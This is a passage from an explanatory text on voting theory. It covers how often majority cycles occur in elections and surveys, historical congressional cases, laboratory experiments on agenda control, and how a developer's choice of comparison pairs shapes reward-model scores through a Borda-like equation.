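The calculation assumes that each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking. A voter can rank three options in six ways, so three voters can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. A cycle arises if each voter holds a different one of the three rankings in Condorcet's example, which can happen in six ways. Another six combinations produce a cycle in the opposite direction, so the chance of a cycle is 12 in 216, or 5.6 per cent.

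With 101 voters the chance is 8.7 per cent, and it barely rises after that. If the three contests were independent coin tosses, it would be 25 per cent, because two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles. But each voter's own ranking is consistent, which links the contests. Somebody who prefers A to B prefers B to C only one time in three, since B already has one option above it, and a cycle needs a majority for both. For a very large electorate, the chance is

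P(cycle) = 1/4 − (3 / 2π) × arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.088

where 1/3 is the size of the correlation between any two of the contests.

Adding options makes much more difference than adding voters. Simulations with 25 voters give these figures:

| Number of options | Chance that there is no Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.4% |
| 4 | 16.6% |
| 5 | 24.2% |
| 7 | 35.7% |
| 10 | 47.5% |

The chance of a majority cycle approaches certainty as the number of options grows. According to Kurrild-Klitgaard, Riker thought people fail to notice real cycles because they seldom know one another's full rankings.

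### Why slight similarities change the result

Equal likelihood sounds like a neutral assumption, but it makes every head-to-head contest a near-tie, and chance sometimes breaks those ties in a circle.

Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman (2002) treat voters as a sample from a larger population and ask how often the majorities in the sample match those in the population. They base the population's preferences on surveys instead of assuming that every ranking is equally common. If the population has a clear majority ranking, a large enough sample will almost always reproduce it.

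Even a very slight leaning among voters can make cycles rare in a large electorate. If six voters in every hundred rank the options A, B, C and the other 94 rank them at random, any given voter has a 53 per cent chance of preferring A to B, and the same chance of preferring B to C and A to C. The chance of a cycle is then below 3 per cent with 1,001 voters and about one in a billion with 10,001. As before, this holds only if the voters who lean one way are not themselves split into groups whose rankings form a cycle.

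According to Feld and Grofman's *Partial single-peakedness*, Richard Niemi used simulations in 1969 to show that a majority winner becomes more likely as more voters' rankings fit a common line.

Other models place voters and candidates on a map and assume that voters prefer whichever candidate is closer. Song (2021), in *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle*, describes how Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann compared several models with real ballots and survey answers and found that the map model fitted best. When they used it to simulate a million elections with 1,000 voters each, about 0.5 per cent contained a cycle, and the share fell towards zero as they added voters.

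### What ranked ballots show

Elections in which voters rank the candidates offer the most direct evidence. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, examined nearly 2,000 of them and more than 22,000 polls from a free online voting service.

| Source of the rankings | Contests | No Condorcet winner | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998–2024 | 538 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Scottish local councils, mostly 2012, 2017 and 2022 | 1,070 | 14 | 1.3% |
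| Australian state and mayoral elections, 2015–2023 | 328 | 0 | 0% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 5,884 | 26.4% |

Only 16 of 1,936 elections, or 0.8 per cent, had no Condorcet winner. The 1,936 elections had between five and seven candidates on average, and if all rankings were equally likely, at least a quarter would have had no Condorcet winner.

The online polls look much closer to Riker's expectations, but they are also much smaller. The polls that had a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options. Some of the others may have lacked a winner because of a tie, which is common when few people vote. Andrew Myers, who runs the service, looked for cycles in an earlier set of 10,354 polls. He found them in 17 per cent of polls with at least 10 votes, but in only 2.1 per cent of those with at least 100 and 1.2 per cent of those with at least 300. Boards and committees are more like the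 smallest polls than like a national electorate, so cycles may still be a practical problem for them.

Both American elections without a Condorcet winner were close local races. In Minneapolis in 2021, about 10,000 people voted for a council member in Ward 2. Head to head, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. Worlobah won the seat under the city's elimination method.

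Majorities cycled in a 2022 race for a school board seat in Oakland, California. Head to head, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) describes it as the first documented election without a Condorcet winner in which voters could rank every candidate. Manigo had the fewest first-choice votes and was eliminated, and Hutchinson then defeated Resnick. If Resnick had not run, Manigo would have beaten Hutchinson.

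When there is no Condorcet winner, the choice of counting method can change who wins. Todd and Volić applied three established methods for resolving cycles to the 16 elections. All three gave the same result wherever they produced a clear winner. But Todd and Volić's own method, which adapts the algorithm behind Google's original search rankings, gave the same winner as the others in only six of the 16. In Minneapolis, Arab won under their method and Worlobah won under the other three.

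Most of the Scottish contests filled several seats at once, so instead of a single Condorcet winner it is better to look for a group of candidates, one for each seat, who each beat everyone outside the group. *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (2023) found no such group in 18 of 1,049 contests, or 1.7 per cent. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) looked for a single Condorcet winner in 1,171 elections, most of them Scottish, and found none in 13, or 1.1 per cent.

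These low figures may partly reflect short ballots. Many Scottish voters rank only a few candidates, and researchers usually treat the rest as tied for last place. These ties make a cycle less likely to appear, even if the voters have preferences among the candidates they left out.

Cycles also sometimes appear among the candidates ranked below the Condorcet winner. Grofman reports that every election in the ranked-ballot data he studied with Feld had a Condorcet winner, but only two thirds had a completely consistent majority ranking. Even in the worst case, only 2 per cent of possible trios of candidates formed a cycle.

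### What surveys show

Most countries do not ask voters to rank candidates, so researchers use surveys. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, analyzed surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. More than 420,000 respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into a ranking and looked for majority cycles.

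The study found no cycles in the 212 parliamentary elections and one in the 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011. The Peruvian cycle disappeared when the researchers weighted the answers to correct for under-represented groups of voters. They also checked every possible trio of parties or candidates within each election, and five of the 8,099 trios formed a cycle.

A survey can miss a cycle by chance, so researchers drew 10,000 new random samples from each survey's respondents and repeated the analysis. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, none of the 10,000 samples contained a cycle at the top.

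The Dutch election of 2017 helps to explain why close contests so rarely produce cycles. Among 938 respondents, the centre-left party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Because D66 also narrowly beat GroenLinks, reversing both of those results would have created a cycle. Both margins were small, but the only strict ranking that helps to reverse both is GroenLinks, VVD, D66, and just 50 respondents held it. Respondents who preferred GroenLinks to the VVD usually preferred D66 to the VVD too, so a few more of them would shrink the VVD's lead over GroenLinks but widen D66's lead over the VVD.

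The missing ranking is the one that puts the middle party last. Fewer than 20 per cent of respondents ranked D66 below both of the others. Across all the elections, people generally gave lower ratings to parties further from their own position on the left-right scale. This did not make everyone's preferences single-peaked, but it was enough to keep majorities consistent.

Cycles were similarly rare in a larger collection of German surveys, in which voters rated leading politicians about once a month between 1977 and 2019. Song examined 181,579 trios of politicians from 1,022 of these surveys and found cycles, including some that involved ties, in 206 trios, or about one in 881.

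Surveys cover only the parties and candidates their organisers choose to ask about. Barbaro and Kurella had to drop a few elections, mainly American presidential ones, because the surveys covered only two candidates. They also note that earlier researchers had found likely cycles in the Danish election of 1994 and the American election of 2016.

Rankings outside politics can be much less orderly. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) treats many kinds of data as elections, including Tour de France results and rankings of cities. Overall, 86 per cent of these elections had an option that strictly beat every other, but only 37 per cent of the city rankings did. Many of the rest had ties, not cycles. Still, cycles seem to be rare in politics because of how people think about parties and candidates, so they need not be rare in every group that ranks things.

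### Majority favourites who lose

These data support Riker's other claim, that different voting methods pick different winners, much more strongly. A Condorcet winner nearly always exists, but that party or candidate often doesn't come first in ordinary elections. In Barbaro and Kurella's surveys, the Condorcet winner became the largest party in 61 per cent of parliamentary elections under proportional representation and 68 per cent under plurality rules. In presidential elections, the Condorcet winner came first 79 per cent of the time.

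D66 was the sixth-largest party in the Netherlands in 2010, with 7 per cent of the vote, but it was the Condorcet winner, meaning it would have beaten each rival in a one-on-one vote. Many voters preferred it to a given rival but liked another party best. Proportional representation aims to represent parties according to their support and leaves them to bargain over who governs, so this result need not be a failure of the system. Condorcet winners joined the government after 89 per cent of elections under proportional representation.

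Mexico's presidential election of 2000 is harder to defend. Vicente Fox won with the most votes, although the survey suggests that he would have lost to each of the other main candidates head to head. It also suggests that Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas Solórzano, who came third, would have beaten each of his main rivals.

Some real elections with ranked ballots resemble Malkevitch's classroom example. In the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, Kurt Wright had the most first-place votes, Bob Kiss won under the elimination method, and Andy Montroll was the Condorcet winner. In Alaska's 2022 special election for Congress, the Condorcet winner, Nick Begich, was the first of the three candidates eliminated. Because each election had a Condorcet winner, neither had a cycle at the top.

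Failures to elect the Condorcet winner are uncommon when voters can rank the candidates. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) found that the elimination method almost always chose the Condorcet winner. In Barbaro and Kurella's surveys, 93 per cent of Borda winners were also Condorcet winners. These results support Mackie's view that the more careful methods usually agree, but they give little reason for confidence in plurality voting, which many countries use.

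### Known cycles and the Romanian election of 2009

Some researchers have collected reported cases of cycles instead of testing a complete set of elections. Gehrlein (2006) surveyed the empirical studies and concluded that cycles are not widespread but do occur, typically when there are many candidates. He also found cases in which someone had deliberately created a cycle to gain an advantage. A 2014 survey by Ad van Deemen, mentioned by Song, found cycles in 25 of 265 elections.

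That is more than 9 per cent, over ten times the rate in Todd and Volić's elections. Part of the gap is probably because researchers are more likely to publish articles about elections with cycles, which are more interesting. Van Deemen's survey also included votes in small bodies such as parliaments. He thought the practical importance of cycles was an open question, but most of the large collections of ballots and surveys became available later.

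Large electorates have produced a few probable cycles. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found one in a poll that asked Danish voters to compare possible prime ministers in pairs. He later pointed out a similar case in Romania.

Eleven candidates stood in Romania's presidential election of 2009. Traian Băsescu and Mircea Geoană received the most votes and went on to a runoff, which Băsescu won by 50.3 per cent to 49.7. During the campaign, pollsters had also asked about other possible pairings. The mathematician Warren D. Smith used these polls to infer two cycles:

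- Voters preferred Crin Antonescu to Băsescu, Băsescu to Geoană, and Geoană to Antonescu.
- Voters preferred Sorin Oprescu to Băsescu, Băsescu to Geoană, and Geoană to Oprescu.

Smith estimated a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one of these cycles was real. If he was right, the president was less popular than two candidates voters had eliminated in the first round.

His figures allow for the size of the polls, but voters may have changed their minds between polls or might have behaved differently in a real runoff. Băsescu's lead over Geoană was so small that if one voter in 300 had switched sides, Geoană would have beaten all three of the others and there would have been no cycle among them. There may also have been fraud. This was probably a cycle, but the official results alone would have shown no sign of it.

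### What ballots cannot show

In most elections, each voter picks one candidate. As Song points out, the totals then show only how many voters put each candidate first, not how they ranked the others. Cycles could therefore have occurred in thousands of past elections without showing up in the results.

Even complete rankings cover only the candidates who ran. In Oakland, if any one of the three candidates had not run, there would have been a clear winner and no sign of a cycle. Manigo received the fewest first-choice votes, and somebody who expects to come last has good reason not to run. Without Manigo, Hutchinson would have looked like the clear majority choice. Parties and donors also remove possible candidates before voters see a ballot, which was part of Dowding's objection to the evidence that cycles are rare. Nobody knows how many of those missing candidates would have created a cycle.

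Rankings of candidates may also be poor evidence about policies. When voters decide several questions separately, their ballots do not record how they rank the possible packages of outcomes. California put 28 statewide propositions to its voters in 1990, and Steven Brams, Marc Kilgour and William Zwicker examined about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County. No voter was on the winning side of all 28. This is unsurprising, since there were more than 268 million possible combinations of answers, and it does not prove that there was a cycle. But we cannot tell from the ballots whether a majority would have preferred some other package.

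The data refute Riker's claim that cycles are nearly universal if the claim is about the parties and candidates in large elections. They don't settle Ingham's point about the far longer list of policies available to a legislature, and most of Riker's historical examples come from legislatures.

### The Powell amendment

In 1956 the US House of Representatives considered a bill to help pay for school construction. Adam Clayton Powell, a Democrat from New York, proposed an amendment to deny the money to any state that did not comply with the Supreme Court's decisions on segregation. The House adopted the amendment 225 to 192 (Voteview, *84th Congress > House > Vote 122*) and then rejected the amended bill.

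Academe Blog's *Parsing the Paradoxical Nature of Politics* (2013) retells Riker's account, in which he divides the House into three groups and infers how each ranked the three possible outcomes: the original bill, the amended bill and no bill.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | No bill | Amended bill | Original bill |
| Northern Democrats | Amended bill | Original bill | No bill |
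| Southern Democrats | Original bill | No bill | Amended bill |

Republicans generally opposed federal aid but favoured integration. Northern Democrats wanted both. Southern Democrats wanted the aid, but not if integration was a condition.

Any two of these groups formed a majority. Republicans and northern Democrats preferred the amended bill to the original, Republicans and southern Democrats preferred no bill to the amended one, and the two groups of Democrats preferred the original bill to none. On these rankings, majority preferences formed a cycle, and "no bill" won because it entered the voting last.

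Riker also suggested an explanation without a cycle. If Republicans ranked the original bill above the amended one, the original would have beaten both alternatives. But Republicans who wanted no bill at all could still have voted for the amendment, knowing it would drive southern Democrats away from the bill, and then voted against the amended bill. Their recorded votes would be the same whether or not there was a cycle. If as few as 17 of the amendment's 225 supporters voted for it only to kill the bill, an honest vote would have defeated the amendment by 209 to 208.

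People at the time knew about this tactic. The Harvard Crimson's *Powell's Amendments*, written when Powell was planning to use his amendments again, describes a familiar game in which conservative Republicans "gleefully" joined in and southerners then helped defeat the bill. The article makes strategic voting plausible but does not show how many members voted that way in 1956.

If the strategic explanation is right, Riker had to explain why Northern Democrats didn't defeat the trick by voting against the amendment. The House would then have chosen between the original bill and no bill, and they preferred the original. In a later version of his account, Riker dropped the claim of a natural cycle and argued that constituents' irrational preferences kept these members from voting against desegregation. They would have had to defend at home a vote that looked like support for segregation.

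In *Assuming irrational actors* (2003), a chapter of *Democracy Defended*, Mackie replies that the same issues came before the House in 1957. The legislators who had failed to vote strategically against the amendment in 1956 voted strategically this time. If their constituents had made such a vote impossible, it is hard to see how they managed it a year later. A defender of Riker could say that they had learned from their defeat, but that is not the explanation Riker gave. Mackie develops a third explanation, which Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers had proposed in 1990.

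The House also never voted on the original bill against no bill, so Riker had to infer that the original would have passed. There was at least one other option, the Eisenhower administration's own programme. On the same day, the House voted 262 to 158 against sending the bill back to be replaced with that programme, according to Voteview's *84th Congress > House > Vote 123*. Some of the 158 members in favour may have wanted the programme, in which case "no bill" was not their first choice. Others may have hoped to delay any bill at all, and the two groups can't be distinguished from the vote alone.

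### The Wilmot Proviso, the Convention and the election of 1860

Riker saw the same pattern in an earlier dispute. In 1846 President Polk asked Congress for money to begin acquiring land from Mexico, and northern Democrats in the House proposed an amendment, the Wilmot Proviso, to ban slavery on that land. The options were the money alone, the money with the ban, and no money and no ban. Riker claimed that majorities cycled among the three, and that the last option initially prevailed although it was the least wanted.

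Mackie, in *Unmanipulating the manipulation* (2003), objects that Riker misread a vote in the congressional record. When Mackie corrects the error, the cycle disappears. He attributes the initial failure of the request to "mischiefs and blunders" rather than to any deep instability in what members wanted. This kind of objection is stronger than a rival guess about motives because other historians can check the record.

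The dispute over whether majorities cycled at the Constitutional Convention of 1787 is about which proposals count as the same option. In *More of Riker's cycles debunked* (2003), Mackie argues that Riker treated similar but distinct proposals as identical. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats a modified version of A, the three votes do not form a cycle. Mackie thinks it more plausible to treat the proposals as distinct, which eliminates both the cycle and the tie.

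The 1860 presidential election leaves the most room for interpretation. Riker even blamed the Civil War on the use of slavery to split the existing majority. Mackie (2003) rejects this argument and nearly every other published example of a harmful cycle. Dowding thinks Mackie's book shows how readily scholars repeat weakly supported claims that suit the prevailing opinion.

But Mackie, like Riker, has no record of how voters in 1860 ranked the four main candidates. A voter could rank them in 24 ways but could vote for only one. The returns show how many people voted for Lincoln, but not how many preferred Douglas to Bell, or how many of Bell's supporters would have taken Lincoln over Douglas. To judge whether there was a cycle, researchers have to guess those numbers from speeches, newspapers and regional loyalties, and quite different guesses fit the same returns.

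## What agenda control achieves in real and laboratory groups

Because the election of 1860 cannot be rerun with a different list of candidates, researchers test the effect of agendas in the laboratory. They give several groups the same preferences, change only the agenda and see whether the groups choose differently. The best-known experiments of this kind grew out of a real vote that two researchers had tried to steer.

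### The flying club

Charles Plott, who had proved the 1967 theorem about stable winners, and Michael Levine belonged to a flying club with about 65 members. The club had to decide how many aircraft to have and which types. Plott and Levine (1978) recount in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* that earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred. Members held strong and conflicting opinions about those that remained. The club was to meet once and decide by majority vote.

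A meeting can't compare several hundred fleets two at a time, so the club needed a shorter list of questions. One of the two researchers wrote the list to lead the club to the fleet they wanted, and the other members did not know this was its purpose. The plan was risky because, according to Plott (1986) in *Dimensions of Parallelism*, nobody had tested the theory behind the agenda, and the other members' preferences were largely unknown.

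Each question split the remaining fleets into two groups, and the answer eliminated one group. Members voted 14 to 6 for a fleet of seven planes. Later they split 10 to 10 over which secondary type of plane should go with the main one. The board's preference settled the tie, and the club ended up with the fleet the agenda's author had intended.

Because of this order, members who wanted a seventh plane only if it was a particular type had to vote on whether to buy one before they knew which type would win. Members never compared one complete fleet with another.

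The tie also shows that the plan nearly failed. If one more of the 20 voters had preferred the other secondary type, the club would have bought a different fleet.

### How grouping the options changes the winner

An invented club of nine members shows how such an agenda works. The club can buy only small planes, only large planes or a mixture, and its members rank these fleets as follows:

- 4 members: small, mixed, large
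- 3 members: large, mixed, small
- 2 members: mixed, large, small

The mixed fleet is the Condorcet winner, beating the small fleet by 5 votes to 4 and the large fleet by 6 to 3, so it would win under any order of pairwise votes if members voted sincerely.

Suppose instead that the first question divides the fleets into groups, and that members vote for whichever group contains their favourite.

| First question | Answer | Second question | Fleet chosen |
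|---|---|---|---|
| Should the fleet include any large planes? | Yes, 5 to 4 | Only large, or mixed? | Mixed, 6 to 3 |
| Should the fleet include any small planes? | Yes, 6 to 3 | Only small, or mixed? | Mixed, 5 to 4 |
| Should all the planes be the same size? | Yes, 7 to 2 | Small or large? | Large, 5 to 4 |

The last agenda eliminates the mixed fleet immediately because few members rank it first. An agenda setter who can group the options therefore has power that she would not have if she could only order pairwise votes, and she can use it even when majority preferences contain no cycle.

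She must predict how people will choose between groups. Some might avoid the group containing their last choice rather than choose the one containing their favourite. If all nine members did so, the club would unanimously reject planes of one size. Plott and Levine's model treats the rule each person follows as a matter of chance. In the invented club, if each of the seven members who want planes of one size has a two-thirds chance of following their favourite, and otherwise avoids their last choice, the agenda eliminates the mixed fleet only about 57 per cent of the time. If the chance of following a favourite is 90 per cent, the figure rises to about 97 per cent.

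### From the club to the laboratory

The flying club's decision by itself proves little about the agenda's influence, because members might have chosen the same fleet under any agenda, and nobody can repeat the meeting to find out. The question of whether the agenda was responsible "can never be answered", in Plott's words, although educated guesses are possible.

To make a better guess, the researchers used a questionnaire sent to members after the decision. It showed the preferences of some members, though their answers may have shifted once they knew the result. The researchers then recruited groups for a series of experiments and gave the participants preferences roughly like the members' by paying each one an amount that depended on which option the group chose. The amounts differed from person to person.

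The researchers used letters of the alphabet as the options so that feelings about aircraft could not affect the vote. Participants knew only their own payments, because club members had not known how strongly others felt. There were fewer options than in the club, but the agenda had the same mathematical structure. Where the researchers changed the preferences, they made the intended result somewhat harder to obtain.

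They then changed the agenda while keeping the preferences fixed, and the groups' choices changed. Plott regards this as decisive evidence that agendas influence decisions in experiments. Levine and Plott had already concluded in an early version of the research, *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions* (1975), that the influence was systematic enough to model mathematically.

Applying the result to the club requires two assumptions. The first is that the preferences in the laboratory were close to those of the members who voted. Anyone who doubts this can repeat the experiment with other preferences, and Plott reported in 1986 that researchers had tried a variety without finding an exception. The second, which is harder to check, is that people in both settings turned their preferences into votes in the same way. A club member may want to please a friend or resent the way the chair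 runs the meeting, and a few dollars for choosing the right letter cannot reproduce those motives. Plott and Levine claimed only that control of the agenda can be enough "within a range of circumstances" whose limits they did not know.

### Groups with no agenda setter

Plott also studied committees that nobody controlled. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, Fiorina and Plott (1978) asked groups of five to choose a point on a blackboard. Each member had an ideal point and earned more the closer the group's choice was to it. Any member could propose a change to the current point, and voting continued until a majority agreed to stop.

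In some groups, one member's ideal point was stable, meaning that no other point could beat it in a majority vote. These groups generally finished at or near it. In other groups, the researchers rearranged the ideal points so that no stable point existed. By McKelvey's theorem, a series of majority votes could then have led almost anywhere, but the outcomes still clustered near where the stable point had been.

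This supports the view that majority decisions stay near the middle of opinion unless somebody steers them away. But the results depended on how much members were paid and on the rule for ending the vote. Groups with high payments finished about 5 units from the stable point on average, and those with low payments more than 20 units away. An earlier experiment by other researchers had ended voting as soon as one proposal had beaten five others. Fiorina and Plott calculated that this rule would have changed 17 of the 40 results in their first series if members had voted in the same way. Control over when voting stops can therefore affect the result even when a stable point exists.

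Self-interest may also not fully explain why groups stay near the middle. Sauermann (2021), in *Prosociality in Majority Decisions*, argues that models of majority decisions leave out people's concern for one another. In an earlier experiment, Sauermann had committees with fixed preferences make a series of decisions. Their choices moved away from the stable point over time, and whether a stable point existed made no noticeable difference. So a Condorcet winner may match a committee's first decision better than its later ones.

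### Setters who can adapt

The flying club's agenda was fixed before the meeting. In theory, a setter who can change her proposals during the voting may do better. *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules* (Kormendi and Plott, 1980) tested such a setter with five-member committees of business students. The committees used the same sort of map as Fiorina and Plott's, with a stable point, but in some committees only one member, the convener, could propose amendments. If a committee passed nothing, the result was a point far from every member's ideal.

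With such a bad fallback, the convener should have been able to insist on their favourite, as the budget setter could when rejection meant no money. In eight committees, the convener was the member whose ideal lay furthest from the stable point, about 131 units away. On average, these committees finished only about 50 units from the stable point, in the convener's direction. The results varied widely, with one committee choosing the stable point exactly and another finishing more than 80 units away. In five other committees, the convener's ideal was 47 units from the stable point, and the average shift was only about 10.

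Kormendi and Plott had predicted that the committees would choose somewhere on the line between the stable point and the convener's ideal. Most came close to it, but the prediction was easy to satisfy because the line runs from no influence to complete control. Conveners usually got less than half of what they wanted, which is a more informative finding. In separate experiments reported in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, Eavey and Miller likewise found that a setter with a monopoly on proposals could bargain with voters but could not impose a favourite.

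Dougherty, Kisaalita and colleagues (2018), in *Stopping rules for majority voting*, gave one member a different power. They ran 49 groups of five on Fiorina and Plott's design, with a computer picking at random who would make each proposal. Some groups stopped by majority vote and others after 15 minutes. In the rest, one member alone decided when to stop. This was always the member furthest from the middle, who in effect chaired the group. The averages for the groups with a stable point were as follows:

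| Who or what ended the voting | Distance from the stable point | Distance from that member's ideal | Rounds of voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority | 7.7 | 134.9 | 7.8 |
| A 15-minute limit | 22.6 | 131.7 | 11.7 |
| The chair alone | 52.7 | 80.0 | 32 |

Chairs benefited from the power to stop the voting, but those who held out longer generally finished no closer to their ideals. One chair kept the group going for 98 rounds. In another group, the first proposal passed and suited the chair fairly well, but the chair carried on in the hope of something better. The next vote took the group back to the middle, where it stayed for most of the 60 rounds.

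These experiments also tested whether cycles give the chair power. In theory, when there is no stable point, a chair who can refuse to stop should be able to hold out for exactly what they want. But chairs in groups without a stable point did not exploit the instability, and they finished farther from their ideals (about 108 units) than chairs in groups with one (80 units).

The 15-minute limit also allowed whoever had the right to propose to wait until time had almost run out and then offer their own ideal outcome, leaving the others to choose between that and a poor starting point. Only one participant tried it. Three of the other four voted against the proposal, although at least two of them would have earned about 60 cents more by accepting it. One called the idea of letting the proposer win "utterly repulsive". The result shows a weakness in backward induction, which assumes that voters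 will accept any improvement however they feel about the person offering it. However, a single group playing for small sums can't show how a legislature would react.

Other experiments confirm that the fallback matters. In the late 1970s, airlines divided the landing slots at four busy American airports in committees that had to agree unanimously. Plott and his colleagues ran experiments in which committees had the same preferences but different rules for what would happen if they failed to agree. The committees divided the slots differently. Members pressed for equal shares, and anyone with a large share had trouble keeping it unless the fallback protected them. Whoever writes the fallback rule can therefore affect the result without making a proposal.

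### Putting your own proposal first

Many chairs control only the order in which a committee considers separate proposals, each of which can pass or fail. Fischbacher and Schudy (*Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*) studied three-member committees that voted on three proposals. Each proposal gave one member six points and took two points from each of the others. A chair chose the order in some committees, and a computer chose it at random in the rest.

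Majority preferences over the possible packages form a cycle. All three members would rather pass all three proposals, which gives everyone two points, than pass none. But a majority would rather pass only two, a different majority would rather pass only one of those two, and a majority would rather pass none than that one. Still, the order of voting should not matter if members are selfish. Each proposal takes points from two of the three members, so they would vote down all three in any order.

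Real participants traded favours. Somebody who supports an early proposal can hope that its beneficiary will repay them later, whereas the beneficiary of the last proposal has no later vote with which to repay anyone. The percentage of members who voted for proposals that cost them points fell steadily through the agenda:

| Position of the proposal | Random order, secret ballot | Chair's order, secret ballot | Random order, open ballot | Chair's order, open ballot |
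|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 35% | 45% | 67% | 75% |
| Second | 22% | 32% | 40% | 51% |
| Third | 10% | 20% | 15% | 28% |

Chairs took advantage of this, putting their own proposal first in 61 per cent of cases, second in 31 per cent and third in 8 per cent. They put it first more often as they gained experience.

Members whose proposals came last took some revenge on the chair. In secret ballots, only 19 per cent of them voted for the first proposal when it was the chair's, compared with 48 per cent when it was an ordinary member's. In open ballots, where the chair could see who had refused, the figures were 60 and 76 per cent. But the chair needed only one other vote, and the member whose proposal came second had good reason to supply it. In open ballots, 87 per cent of these members voted for the chair's proposal when it came first.

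The chair's advantage did not come entirely at the others' expense. In secret ballots, chairs whose own proposal had passed were more likely than ordinary members to return the favour. Committees with a chair also passed more proposals on average (2.16 rather than 1.75 in open ballots), and each one increased the group's total earnings. Fischbacher and Schudy point out that their chairs received the role at random and had to choose some order. People might object more strongly to a chair who rearranged an existing agenda or who had gained the position dishonestly.

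### When control works

The method that worked in the flying club depends on members knowing too little about one another's preferences to look ahead, keeping to the agenda, and being unable to make counter-proposals.

In the invented club of nine, the four members who prefer small planes could defeat the setter if they knew what the others wanted. They would see that choosing planes of one size leads to large planes, their last choice, and could answer no to the first question. The mixed fleet would then win by 6 votes to 3.

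But a chair who relies on exchanges of favours needs members to know who benefits from each proposal. Fischbacher and Schudy contrast their results with an earlier experiment by Alessandra Casella, in which members voted secretly and did not know one another's preferences. Chairs in that experiment used the order of the votes to signal their priorities instead of building coalitions. Publishing members' preferences could therefore protect a committee from misleading groupings while making it easier for a chair to trade votes.

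Keeping to the agenda matters because members can easily undo a bad result if they can return to an earlier question. After the club of nine had chosen large planes, a single motion to reconsider the mixed fleet would have passed by 6 to 3. A rule against reopening settled questions would have protected the setter from that majority, though it sounds like an ordinary rule for keeping order.

The most obvious remedy is to allow counter-proposals, which worked well in the open committees, where every member could make them. Allowing just one rival to make them may achieve much less. *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control* (Eavey, 1987) reports experiments with committees of three in which adding a second body with the same power to propose was not enough to produce the expected benefits of competition.

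Dividing the agenda between setters does not guarantee competition either. Shepsle's model, in which members vote on one dimension at a time, assumes that the people in charge of different subjects make no deals with one another. Eavey and Miller (1995) tested this assumption with setters who each controlled a separate subject. The setters did make deals, and each setter's gain from controlling an agenda depended on the bargain.

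## How the choice of comparison pairs shapes a reward model

Members of a committee can bargain with an agenda setter, take revenge on her or look ahead to the next vote. People who rate AI responses have fewer defences, because they usually judge one pair at a time without knowing what other raters chose. The developer decides which responses to pair and how often. That decision can change which response gets the highest score from the reward model, even if every rater is honest, majorities do not cycle and the developer collects unlimited data.

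### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Suppose a developer has a pool of responses to one prompt and makes each pair by drawing two of them independently. Let D(z) be the share of draws that produce response z. Together these shares are the comparison distribution. Let p(y, z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z, counting a response against itself as a tie, so that p(y, y) = 1/2. The Borda score of y is its average share of the vote against a random draw from the pool:

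B(y) = Σ_z D(z) p(y, z)

With unlimited data, Bradley–Terry fitting chooses the scores r that maximise

Σ_y Σ_z D(y) D(z) p(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z))

At the maximum, a tiny change in any one score makes no difference. Setting the derivative with respect to r(y) to zero and dividing by D(y) gives

Σ_z D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ_z D(z) p(y, z) = B(y)

The left-hand side is the fitted model's predicted win rate for y, so the model predicts every response's average win rate correctly. The predicted rate is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so one response has a higher fitted score than another if and only if it has a higher Borda score.

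The equation is much older than AI. In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's work on ranking tournament players. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied it to language model training, assuming that every pair is equally likely to be compared. Halpern and colleagues state it for any comparison distribution, and the proof above follows theirs.

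The textbook Borda count gives every opponent the same weight. Here each opponent is weighted by how often it appears in the comparisons, which the developer controls. Collecting more data makes the estimates of p more accurate but does not change D.

This gives a developer finer control than an election official has. In the earlier example with 21 voters, B won the Borda count when D was on the ballot, and C won when D was not. If the voters were raters and the candidates were responses, the developer could include D in any proportion. If A, B and C were equally common, B would overtake C once D made up more than one draw in 22.

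Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that if raters always choose the response they like better, a response's Borda score is its percentile in each rater's ranking of the pool, averaged over all raters. As with grading on a curve, the score can change when the developer changes the pool, even if every rater's opinion of the response stays the same.

The averaging matters because the reward model has no information about who made each choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information hidden context. They imagine a college-application assistant whose users mostly come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The assistant learns to leave the subject out, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

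### A different winner without a cycle

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example in which the comparison distribution alone decides the winner. Two equally large groups of raters value three responses as follows:

- Group A: 6 for the first response, 1 for the second, 4 for the third
- Group B: 3 for the first response, 9 for the second, 4 for the third

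Each rater chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using their own group's values. In group A, for example, the first response scores five points higher than the second, so a rater picks the first with probability σ(5), or 99.3 per cent.

| Comparison | Group A | Group B | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First preferred to second | 99.3% | 0.2% | 49.8% |
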